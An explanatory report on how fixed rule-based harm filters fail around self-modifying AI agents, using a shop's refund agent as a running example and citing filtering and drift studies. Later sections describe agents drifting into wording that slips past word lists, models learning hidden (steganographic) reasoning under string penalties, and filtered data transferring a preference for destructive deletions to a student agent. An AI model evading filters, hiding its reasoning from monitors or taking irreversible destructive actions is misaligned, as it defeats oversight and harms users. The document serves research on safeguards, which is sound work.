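# Reliability of fixed rule-based harm filters for AI systems that modify their own behaviour

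## What a fixed harm filter is, and how an AI system changes its own behaviour

A fixed rule-based harm filter is software that sits between an AI system and the outside world and blocks outputs or actions that match a list of rules. People write the rules in advance, and only people can change them. The outputs are usually text, and the actions are things the system does through other software, such as paying a refund, sending a file or running a command. Checks like this, such as firewalls, are much older than language models. Companies now put them around agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the next step and carries it out by calling tools.

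Anyone who writes such a list has a particular system in mind, but some agents change after their makers test them. They store memories, write tools for themselves, revise their working procedures, and in some designs load new weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. Fixed rules and changing agents are already offered together. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched a rule engine for agents, it also announced a memory feature that lets agents "learn from experience", as Computer Weekly reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore tools-up for agentic AI software development*. It is an open question whether a list written for the earlier agent still prevents harm from the later one.

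### Three rules for a shop's agent

Take a shop whose customer-service agent answers questions, issues refunds and looks up customer records. The staff have written three rules for it:

1. Block any reply that contains both "guaranteed" and "cure".
2. Block any refund above 200 euros that a person has not approved.
3. After the agent has read a customer record, block any sending of data outside the company until a person approves.

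The staff wrote Rule 1 to stop the agent from selling a skin cream as a medicine, and the filter can apply it using only the text of the reply. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* documents a commercial word filter that matches entries exactly, in prompts and in replies, and takes up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. Rule 1 needs slightly more logic because its two words may appear anywhere in the reply. AWS also offers a profanity list that it keeps updating. A filter maintained this way is still fixed, because its rules do not change by themselves when the agent changes. *MetaAct* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which a compiler builds the checks from the agent's own execution feedback.

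Rule 2 is about a single action. An agent pays a refund through a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments, so the filter can simply test the amount. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a rule of this type as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

They tested four such functions, which they call gates, on an airline-booking benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong and produced no error message. With gates, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The success rate of the stronger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the paper describes this result as only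 suggestive because it came from five trials per task and was not replicated.

The shop's second rule holds large refunds for a person to decide on instead of forbidding them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access a "prescript". *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents that splits such a rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is a request to the user to confirm. For rule 2, the trigger would be the refund call, the check would be whether the amount is above 200 euros without approval, and the enforcement would be a pause until a member of staff decides.

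Rule 3 is about a sequence of actions. Reading a record or sending a file is fine alone, but the staff worry about a read followed by a send. The filter therefore has to keep a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions. The standard model comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which works through almost the same rule: no program may send a message after it has read a file. Schneider's "security automaton" has two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed. A read moves it to "file read", which has no transition for a send, so the automaton rejects one. Rule 3 adds a person's approval as a way out of the second state.

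AWS offers a product that applies rules to sequences of events. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. The engine checks only events from the same session, and a condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours. So somebody has to choose how long the "after" in rule 3 lasts.

### Refusals and classifiers

A model can also refuse a request without a separate program, because training has shaped its weights so that it tends to refuse certain requests. From the outside, a model's refusal and a filter's block can look alike. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a tester sent OpenAI's o4-mini a question about hunting down a human, and Microsoft's Azure service returned an error before the model had generated anything. The audit counted this as a refusal and flagged it as coming from the provider's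 filter.

The difference is large for a system that changes itself, because an update to the weights can alter a refusal, which is only a tendency of those weights, but leaves a separate program unchanged. AWS argues on its security blog that system prompts and training can both fail, through hallucination or prompt injection (hostile instructions in material that the model reads), so the check belongs outside the model and the agent's code. AWS sells such a check, though the argument holds regardless of who makes it. In its product, the enforcement point (where the filter's decision takes effect) is a gateway that intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools. The product has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

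A learned classifier is also outside the model, but it is a second model trained on examples rather than a set of written rules. It typically returns a score. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines Jev, a guard that returns a probability and lets the developer choose the threshold. One setup in the paper blocks prompts with high scores and admits those with low scores. For prompts in between, it lets the model answer and then scores the answer too. A classifier can catch a phrase that nobody thought to list, but nobody can tell in advance what it will block by reading it, as they could with a written rule such as rule 1.

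Classifiers do not settle what counts as harmful either. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three learned guardrails over 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters, including a word blocklist. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences as unsafe, roughly 1.5% to 4%. Two of the guardrails agreed substantially, but Llama-Guard, the third, agreed less with either.

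Some products combine fixed rules with trained classifiers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an engine whose rules can use a classifier's score as a condition. The text of such a rule is fixed, but its effect changes whenever someone retrains the classifier. None of the shop's three rules uses such a score.

### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist blocks what is on it and allows everything else, while an allowlist allows only what is on it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines both as documented lists that follow from a policy decision. In practice, the main difference is that a denylist lets through actions that nobody foresaw, while an allowlist blocks them.

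All three of the shop's rules are denylist rules. An allowlist for replies would limit the agent to stock phrases, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence. An allowlist for actions is practical, because the agent calls tools by name and there are few of them. Once a customer attaches a policy to AWS's gateway, the gateway blocks every call by default. "Permit" rules then allow particular calls, and "forbid" rules override the permit rules. If the shop's agent writes itself a new tool, the shop's denylist has no entry for it, so the tool runs. An allowlist of named tools would block the new tool until someone added its name.

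### How the agent changes itself

A self-modifying system is an AI system whose own activity changes its later behaviour. Researchers call such systems "self-evolving" or "self-improving" agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions: the change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist, and the agent must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. An agent that looks up answers in an unchanging manual does not qualify. The survey describes evolution without any human involvement as an aspiration, not the current norm, so most of today's systems meet the definition only in part. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that they are nevertheless moving from the laboratory into deployment.

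The most useful notation for the process comes from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. They write the agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ stands for the weights and other state on the model's side, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow, the order in which the agent does things and the routes by which it passes work on. An update is one change to any of these. It comes about in five steps, which the shop's agent can illustrate:

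1. The agent acts. It has a goal, say to settle a complaint about a late parcel, and it produces a trace τₜ, in which it apologises and refunds 40 euros.
2. It receives feedback fₜ. The customer closes the ticket within a minute and leaves five stars.
3. A proposal mechanism turns trace and feedback into a set of candidate updates Δₜ. One candidate might be a note in memory, "offer a refund early"; another might be a small script that apologises and refunds in a single call.
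4. A selection policy picks one candidate, δₜ, or none. It relies on an estimate of usefulness ûₜ and on an authorisation condition cₜ, the safety evidence that an update needs before the agent may keep it.
5. The system commits the update, and the agent is now Aₜ₊₁. Tomorrow it offers refunds sooner.

Current methods can change an AI system's memory, tools, workflow or weights. MemGPT changes memory by moving information between the model's immediate context and a longer-lived store. Voyager adds tools by building a library of skills from experience and using them in later tasks. Traversal-as-Policy changes the workflow by distilling the logs of earlier runs into a tree of permitted steps that the agent then follows. Changes to weights are the least developed, and Chen and colleagues treat them as a frontier with less evidence. These changes usually use an adapter, a small set of extra weights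 that a deployment can select or load for later tasks. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to weights are also slower, while changes to prompts, memory, tools and control logic are typically faster and easier to reverse.

The harm filter is separate from Aₜ and can be written as F(x, τ) → {pass, block}, where x is the output or action the agent proposes and τ is the trace so far. It has no subscript t because it stays the same from step to step, as long as the agent cannot access it. The filter operates only in step 1. The note about early refunds never passes through it, because the note is neither a reply nor a refund. The condition cₜ checks updates, and a system can have a strict filter but almost no cₜ. However, a block does affect learning indirectly. Reddy and colleagues' gates return a reason with each rejection so that the agent can plan again, and anything they return to the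 agent can become feedback in step 2.

This can happen without bad intentions or an attacker. An update can be useful, honest and harmless when the system commits it but cause trouble in a later context. In tests, experience from benign tasks has made some web and embodied agents less safe.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

People who call a filter reliable may mean that it blocks what its rules describe, or that blocking those things prevents the harm. These claims need different evidence, and a filter can block everything its rules describe without preventing the harm.

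For simple rules, it is feasible to write software that does what the rules say. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For rule 1, that algorithm is a search for two words. People still make mistakes when they turn a written rule into code. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the description of a refund rule allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, which excludes a refund of exactly $500.

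If the code is correct, Rule 2 ensures that the shop never issues a refund above 200 euros without approval. This is an invariant, a property that holds at every step of every trace. It does not depend on how the agent reasons or what it has learned, but it guarantees only what its wording states.

Whether blocking prevents harm depends on what the agent produces. Coverage is the share of the agent's harmful outputs and actions that the rule list blocks, and the miss rate is one minus coverage. A false alarm is a harmless output or action that the filter blocks. Suppose the shop's agent drafts 50 false medical claims in a month and rule 1 stops 40 of them, giving 80% coverage for that harm. If the agent then starts describing creams differently and rule 1 stops only 10 of the next 50 false claims, coverage falls to 20%, even though the rule hasn't changed and the software has no fault. This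 is drift, a change over time in what the system says or does, or in what its words and actions amount to. False alarms vary just as much from rule to rule. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, one gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, while only 5% of another's rejections were correct, although both ran as coded.

Rule 3 is the clearest case of an update that separates what a rule tests for from what the shop wants it to prevent. The shop wants customer data to stay inside the company. No filter can test for that directly, so the rule tests for a read followed by a send. Schneider notes in a footnote that monitors of this type always enforce a policy that implies the absence of information flow but is not equivalent to it. In the shop, the implication holds only as long as customer data can reach the agent only through a read that the filter has on record. Suppose the agent saves a customer's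 address to memory on Monday and, in a new session on Tuesday, sends it to an outside marketing firm without opening any record. If the filter's history restarts with each session, as it does in AWS's engine, it contains no read before the send, so rule 3 lets the address leave the company even though the filter has followed its rules on both days.

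## How a rule list decides, and what it misses from the start

A rule list has gaps as soon as it is written, before the agent has modified itself. Any coverage the list loses later adds to these gaps, so it helps to know how large they are and what causes them.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent drafts the reply "This cream is a GUARANTEED cure for eczema!" The filter first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. Here it would make the capitals lowercase and drop the exclamation mark. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for cybersecurity work, describes a keyword search that starts this way. To estimate how much security content certain training datasets held, the developers removed web and email addresses, standardised special characters and spaces, and ignored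 case. Normalising discards information, and what is safe to discard depends on the rule. The shop's rule 3 would not work without email addresses, because they show whether data is leaving the company.

Next, the filter looks for patterns. Rule 1 requires both "guaranteed" and "cure", and somebody has to decide whether "cure" must be a whole word. If it can match inside a longer word, the rule blocks "Delivery is guaranteed before your manicure". If it must be a whole word, the rule passes "Guaranteed: this cream cures eczema". The staff can add "cures" and "cured", but the same question comes up for every entry in every language. The security keywords were all English, so the search found nothing in non-English prompts, and the developers left those prompts out of the analysis.

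The filter then combines the matches. Rule 1 joins two words with "and", while the security search counted matches and compared the total with a threshold. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks, and it uses two kinds of rule for tool calls. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds. The shop's rule 2 is a "precondition" rule.

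Finally, the filter blocks the action, lets it through or asks a person, and the order in which it checks its lists can change the result. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and the first match decides. An agent product from Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose the shop allows the refund tool in general and puts refunds above 200 euros on the ask list. With the same entries, a 250-euro refund waits for a person under Anthropic's order but goes straight through under Docker's. Course slides from UT Austin on agent permissions warn that asking can also lead to "prompt fatigue", where people have seen so many requests that they approve them without reading.

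### Where misses and false alarms come from

Let H be the set of outputs and actions that are harmful, and L the set that the rule list blocks. The correct blocks are H ∩ L, the part the two sets share. The misses are H ∖ L, the part of H outside L, and the false alarms are L ∖ H. In this notation, coverage and a second measure, precision, are:

coverage = |H ∩ L| / |H|

precision = |H ∩ L| / |L|

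Precision is the share of blocks that are right. A filter makes no errors only if H = L, which is hard to achieve because people define L by what a text or call looks like and H by what it does. "Two weeks of this cream and your eczema is gone for good" is in H but contains neither of rule 1's words. "We can't offer a guaranteed cure, so please see a doctor" is in L, although it is the answer the shop wants its agent to give. The staff could add the pair "eczema" and "gone" to stop the false claim, but the filter would then also block an apology that the eczema cream is gone from the shelves.

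People who write rule lists can choose which error to accept. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) required a hand-made blocklist to flag all 230 labelled examples of text about hostile machines and similar beings, while removing less than 10% of a training dataset.

Actions have the same problem. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares two uses of one network command: one sends routine usage data, and the other sends stolen data to an attacker's server. The paper argues that pattern rules suit dangers with a stable signature but are the wrong tool, however well written, when a harmless and a harmful action look identical. That goes a little too far for this example, because the two commands have different destinations, and a rule can check the destination if the company knows every server its agent should contact. The argument does hold for two uploads to the same permitted server that differ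 only in the file's contents.

Could the staff close the gaps by listing more combinations? A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 ≈ 167 billion triples

A person who judged one pair per second for 40 hours a week would need more than six and a half years to judge all the pairs. AWS's word filter holds at most 10,000 entries, enough for 0.02% of them. An agent with 40 tools can also make 40⁴ = 2,560,000 different sequences of four calls, without counting the different arguments each call could take.

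In practice people write patterns that each cover many combinations and treat them all alike. If the shop has one tool for reading customer records and one for sending data out, a read comes before a send in 9,283 of the 2.56 million sequences, and rule 3 covers all of them in one line. Nobody has looked at these cases individually, and some are harmless, such as reading a customer's address and sending it to the courier who delivers the parcel.

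### Why most blocks can be wrong

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter has 95% coverage and blocks 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is right in 95 of 10,094 blocks, or about 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, c the coverage and f the false-alarm rate,

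precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

To be right half the time at the same coverage, the filter could block only about 1 in 10,500 harmless messages.

The example's 95% coverage at a 1% false-alarm rate also looks generous. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested learned guard models on financial, medical and legal prompts at that false-alarm rate. Four older models in the comparison found between 22.7% and 43.5% of the harmful prompts overall. These were trained classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about rule lists.

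In the formula, p depends on the agent's behaviour, so an update can change it while the filter stays the same. If an update made harmful messages a hundred times as common, raising p to 1 in 100, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 49%. The staff would see that a much larger share of the filter's blocks were correct, even though harmful messages reaching customers had risen from 5 per million to 500 per million.

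### How word lists score when nothing adapts

Much of the evidence on word lists comes from filtering web text for training language models. The documents do not change in response to the filter, so this evidence shows what a list misses or wrongly removes from the start. Documents are longer than chat replies, though, so they are more likely to contain a listed word.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a large training dataset whose makers removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. With C4's other filters in place, it cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million. The team sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual; others dealt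 with medicine, science or law. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates are estimates, because a statistical model assigned the dialects, but the gap is very wide. A false alarm in autocomplete removes one suggestion, and the list did much more damage when it was used to filter training data. The paper recommends against using blocklists to build web datasets.

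For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless but similar in wording. They tested four learned detectors and no word lists, but the cases also show a limit of any word list. A sentence that denounces hate by quoting it contains every word of the quotation, so a list that blocks the original on its words also blocks the denunciation. The learned detectors could use context but often failed to. Google Jigsaw's Perspective, the most accurate of the four, was right on 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones, and on only 15.6% of the denunciations that quote hate. When the testers put spaces between the letters of a word, two detectors built on the language model BERT recognised fewer than half of the hateful sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages.

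Those detectors are old, but a recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, suggests that the difficulty persists. It tested four filters, including the C4 word list. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They would also have kept 91.3% of what three newer guard models flagged, so the learned systems did no better by this measure. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary text. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one guard model put under toxicity and harmful representation, although three of the filters target that kind of content.

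In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent comparison of a rule list with a learned filter. They wanted to train language models that lack certain biological knowledge, which they used as a proxy for knowledge useful to someone planning an attack. To build the list, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers and kept 6,178 terms after checks. The filter removed any document containing two or more of these terms. On test documents, it caught 98% of the targeted material. Its precision was 58%, or 44% when the test included ordinary web pages.

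Both numbers should be read with caution because the test material favours the list. It came largely from the same collection of papers that supplied the terms, or from rewritten versions of those papers. About 36% of the documents in the wider test were ones the list was meant to catch. The share on the open web is far smaller, so precision there is probably lower still. Any of about 19 million pairs of terms can satisfy the rule "two or more of 6,178 terms", so many false alarms are unsurprising.

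The team then compared two ways of filtering the data for the last phase of training. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. When a trained classifier reviewed the list's hits and could overrule them, the share fell to 4.96%. Models trained on the two versions scored almost the same on the unwanted biology, 29.9% and 30.4%, against 39.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. On general knowledge, the list-only model scored 55.5% and the other 57.9%. The small differences between the two filtered models may be partly chance, but the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone removed, with little loss of protection.

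Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried something similar in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, using a list of names linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their two best classifiers reached F1 scores, which combine coverage and precision, of 0.94 and 0.96 on artificial test documents. They did not score the list because they had designed it to find only some of the harmful content, and adding it to the 0.94 classifier did not consistently help. When they used the 0.96 classifier as a second check on real training data, the filtering no longer reduced the model's harmful knowledge.

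These are all filters for training data. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tests a guard that checks drafts against patterns before they go out, which is closer to the shop's case. On 29 drafts, the guard's precision was 0.733 and its coverage 0.688, which corresponds to 11 correct blocks, 4 false alarms and 5 misses. The testers wrote many of the drafts to get past the published patterns, and the paper warns against reading the figures as rates for everyday traffic.

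Differences in vocabulary and test difficulty probably explain much of the large gap in coverage between this guard and the biology list. Virology papers are full of terms that hardly anyone uses elsewhere. A false claim about a skin cream needs only everyday words, so rule 1 is likely to do much worse than 98%.

### What lists do well

Rule lists are fast. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the biology project by one of the organisations behind it, describes the list stage as simple string lookups that run on ordinary processors and take very little computation or time compared with a learned model. About 90% of documents passed at this stage, so the classifier never had to process them.

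Rule lists are also predictable, because the same input and stored state give the same verdict. A rule can also hold when other settings are loosened. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, a matching deny rule blocks a tool even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Language models are less dependable at applying written rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well ten leading language models and five guard models applied safety policies and found the models far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts.

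People can read a list and repair it line by line. The developers of the security search traced many of their false alarms to 17 of 795 keywords and excluded them from the count. *EGS* (2026), on a safety filter for educational chatbots, reports that "hate speech" scored high as a risky term, although a pupil may well ask how it differs from free speech. The team removed such terms or gave them less weight, and ended with 350 keywords. A classifier has no list to edit, so its developers usually have to retrain it or change its threshold, and either can change other verdicts too. Written rules can also be used in formal proofs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates rules for tool calls into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and allows a call only with a proved guarantee.

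A list can be complete in a narrow domain. Rule 2 has no misses if the refund tool is the shop's only way to pay money back and the harm is exactly what the rule describes. But if the staff want to prevent any customer from receiving more than 200 euros in total without approval, the rule misses two refunds of 150 euros each, and it had this gap from the day they wrote it.

### How denylists and allowlists fail

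The same sets describe both designs. For an allowlist, L is everything outside the permitted set A, so the filter misses anything harmful inside A and wrongly flags every harmless thing that nobody thought to permit.

Wrongful blocks are easier to notice than misses. When an allowlist wrongly blocks a tool, the agent cannot finish its task, a customer complains, and the staff probably hear about it the same day. When a denylist misses something, the filter records no block and work continues as usual. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 for basing access on permission rather than exclusion because a mistake then tends to refuse access, which people soon detect, instead of granting it, which may go unnoticed. In the example of a million messages, the staff could find the 9,999 false alarms by reviewing the blocks. The 5 misses are among the 989,906 messages that passed, and a random sample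 of 1,000 of those would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including one.

An allowlist also leaves people with less to check. If the shop permits 12 of its 40 tools, the number of possible four-call sequences falls from 2.56 million to 20,736. Some evidence suggests that such limits also hold up better when the wording changes. In a small test on simulated services, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) found that rewording attacks lowered a pattern list's block rate by 15 to 25 percentage points but did not weaken usage limits combined with an allowlist of models.

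Complaints reveal an allowlist's errors, but they also push the staff to lengthen it, and each new entry adds its harmful uses to A. A permitted email tool can send a delivery notice or a customer's whole purchase history. The staff can restrict the tool to certain recipients, but the body of the email is still free text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) applies an allowlist even to an agent's free-text replies, using a description of an acceptable answer together with a blocklist. A language model judges whether a reply fits, so this design loses the fixed matching that made the list predictable.

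## When learned associations change and the word list stays the same

Each coverage figure so far describes a list at one moment, tested on one body of text. A word list can catch a harmful meaning only when the agent expresses it in listed words, so its coverage depends on how often the agent does so. A language model's weights determine how likely each next word is in a given context. These probabilities add up to one, so training that makes one phrasing more likely makes others less likely. The shop's rule 1 can therefore lose coverage after an update that had nothing to do with medical claims.

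### Coverage as a function of time

With H and L as before, and Aₜ for the agent after t updates, coverage at time t is the probability that the list blocks a harmful output from Aₜ:

c(t) = P(x ∈ L | x ∈ H, x comes from Aₜ)

If qₜ(w) is the share of the agent's harmful outputs that have the wording w, then

c(t) = Σ qₜ(w), summed over the listed wordings

Since the list is fixed, c(t) changes only when the agent's harmful outputs change. The agent may start making the same false claim in other words. The same words may also come to mean something else, which moves them into or out of H. Suppose the shop begins selling gel nail polish, which "cures" under a lamp. "Guaranteed to cure in 60 seconds" is now a true and harmless reply, but rule 1 still blocks it.

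The number of harmful outputs that pass the filter depends on both its coverage and how many the agent produces. If the agent produces h(t) harmful outputs a month, h(t) × (1 − c(t)) of them pass. Suppose false claims fall from 50 to 10 a month while coverage falls from 95% to 50%. The number reaching customers then doubles, from 2.5 to 5. Self-training can also weaken a model's own refusals, which raises h(t) even if coverage stays the same.

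### Usage that drifts for unrelated reasons

An agent's language can change even when its training doesn't target particular words. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translation programs in a chain. The first turned French into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding them only for how well the second program produced the right German. On BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, the German improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English in the middle fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The training had moved the first program's output away from normal English and towards text that worked better for producing German.

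Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sorted such changes into three types, using a game in which a speaker program describes one of two pictures and a listener program has to pick the right one. In structural drift, the speaker's sentences stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, the sentences stay grammatical but words come to refer to different things, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but it has a private meaning between speaker and listener. For example, one speaker produced "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, and the listener still picked correctly, although a person could only have guessed.

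Pragmatic drift is the hardest of these for a word list to catch, because the words stay the same. In the test that isolated it, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. As the researchers let training change more parts of the speaker and listener programs, the trained listener's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' fell from 92% to 88%. The gap is modest, but inspecting the text would not have revealed it, because every sentence was ordinary English.

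These were small systems built for games and translation. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe the same slow loss of grammar and meaning in dialogue agents tuned to complete tasks. For the way companies now train reasoning models, the best evidence comes from Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer, and they define the drift of a model π as

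LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, E is the average over prompts, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the distributions in this order, the divergence becomes large when the model gives very little probability to text that people would write. This matters for a rule list because people fill it with the words they expect to see.

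Sullivan and Koller prove that LD has no upper limit under answer-only rewards but has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning text before it can change in any way that still leads to that answer. But the finite limit may be large, and the proofs only concern what each kind of training permits, so a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular reward-driven one.

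Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five random seeds for each method. To estimate drift, they cut a model's reasoning short at ten points, showed the fragments to three other models without the question, and had them guess the answer. Reasoning from the reward-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow than reasoning from their supervised counterparts, but Qwen showed almost no difference. The untrained Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The researchers therefore conclude that drift accompanies learning something new. Runs that began from the same Llama or Gemma model also drifted in different directions. The evidence comes only from one dataset and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial models.

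The shop's filter checks replies, whereas these results concern reasoning, so the proofs do not apply directly, though the argument behind them partly does. If the agent is rewarded for closing a ticket, many different replies will close it, and the reward does not determine which one the agent uses. Two shops that start with the same agent and the same word list could therefore develop different gaps in coverage.

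### Lists that age with human language

People also change how they use words, and an agent picks up new usage from customers' messages, web pages and newer training data. Research on abusive language has the longest record of how this affects word lists. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for everyday English words that have become insults. They started from 21,263 entries in nine existing lists and compared old newspapers with modern online posts. Their final lexicon has 19 words with 117 senses, of which 73 are neutral and 44 are derogatory or hateful. "Snowflake" and "ratchet" are typical examples that keep their literal meanings but are also used as insults.

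A list maintainer makes an error with such a word either way, since listing "snowflake" blocks weather reports and omitting it lets the insult through. The count of 19 is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because the selection was strict and excluded very frequent words, among others.

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) likewise describes prebuilt lexicons as losing effectiveness through both misses and false alarms. How quickly this happens is less certain. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and others in which detection scores fell by more than 10–15% on posts written long after the training data. That study tested trained classifiers, and *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) identifies the study's data as Italian posts about immigrants, so the figure can't simply be applied to an English word list. Learned systems face the same problem,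 so *Hatevolution* (2025) scores 20 language models over time instead of once.

Word lists become outdated through deliberate evasion as well as language drift. People who want to insult others and stay online choose words that the moderation software misses, and those words spread because they get through.

### How blocking favours unlisted wording

Training can produce the same effect in an agent that isn't trying to evade the filter and knows nothing about the word list. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes makes false claims about creams, in several wordings, and learns from customers' ratings. When rule 1 blocks a claim, no customer sees or rates it. A false claim that avoids the listed words reaches the customer, who may give it five stars. Training then makes that reply more likely, so in the next round a larger share of the agent's false claims avoids the listed words.

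Training shifts an agent towards false claims in wording the filter doesn't list only if three conditions hold: false claims are rewarded, the agent already uses unlisted wording now and then, and blocking reduces the reward for the listed wording. If honest replies are rewarded just as much as false ones, training may favour honesty instead and so reduce the harm. The danger is greatest where customers reward the harmful content itself.

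Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that penalising particular strings in a model's reasoning removed the strings but not the reasoning behind them (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*). They count this as a reason to avoid such penalties in training.

### Traits that pass through data without listed words

Filtering the training data with the same list can fail to keep bad habits out, as experiments on "subliminal learning" show. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter the sequences and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what remains. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal.

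*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the filter in these experiments that discards every completion containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. This allowlist is much stricter than any that a shop could use for replies. Even so, Cloud's student models named owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). A general tendency towards harmful behaviour also passed through number sequences after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

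Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. Their teacher paraphrased statements unrelated to animals, and the researchers discarded any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or strayed from the original meaning. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, students' preference rose by 19.1 points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves. The gain for owls was not statistically significant. When the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences attacking dolphins, the student's preference for them still rose by 18.1 points.

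In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a preference closer to the shop agent's than a harmless favourite animal. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts over milder steps such as archiving them. The teacher then wrote plans for 400 safe tasks, and the team removed every plan that matched any of 25 deletion-related patterns or named a destructive tool. A student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of ambiguous cases, against 1.2% for the untrained model. The average is a rough guide, because results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Part of the gap came from training on plans of this format in general, and that part vanished when agents could investigate before acting. In that more realistic setting, 33.9% of the student's episodes still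 ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the baseline.

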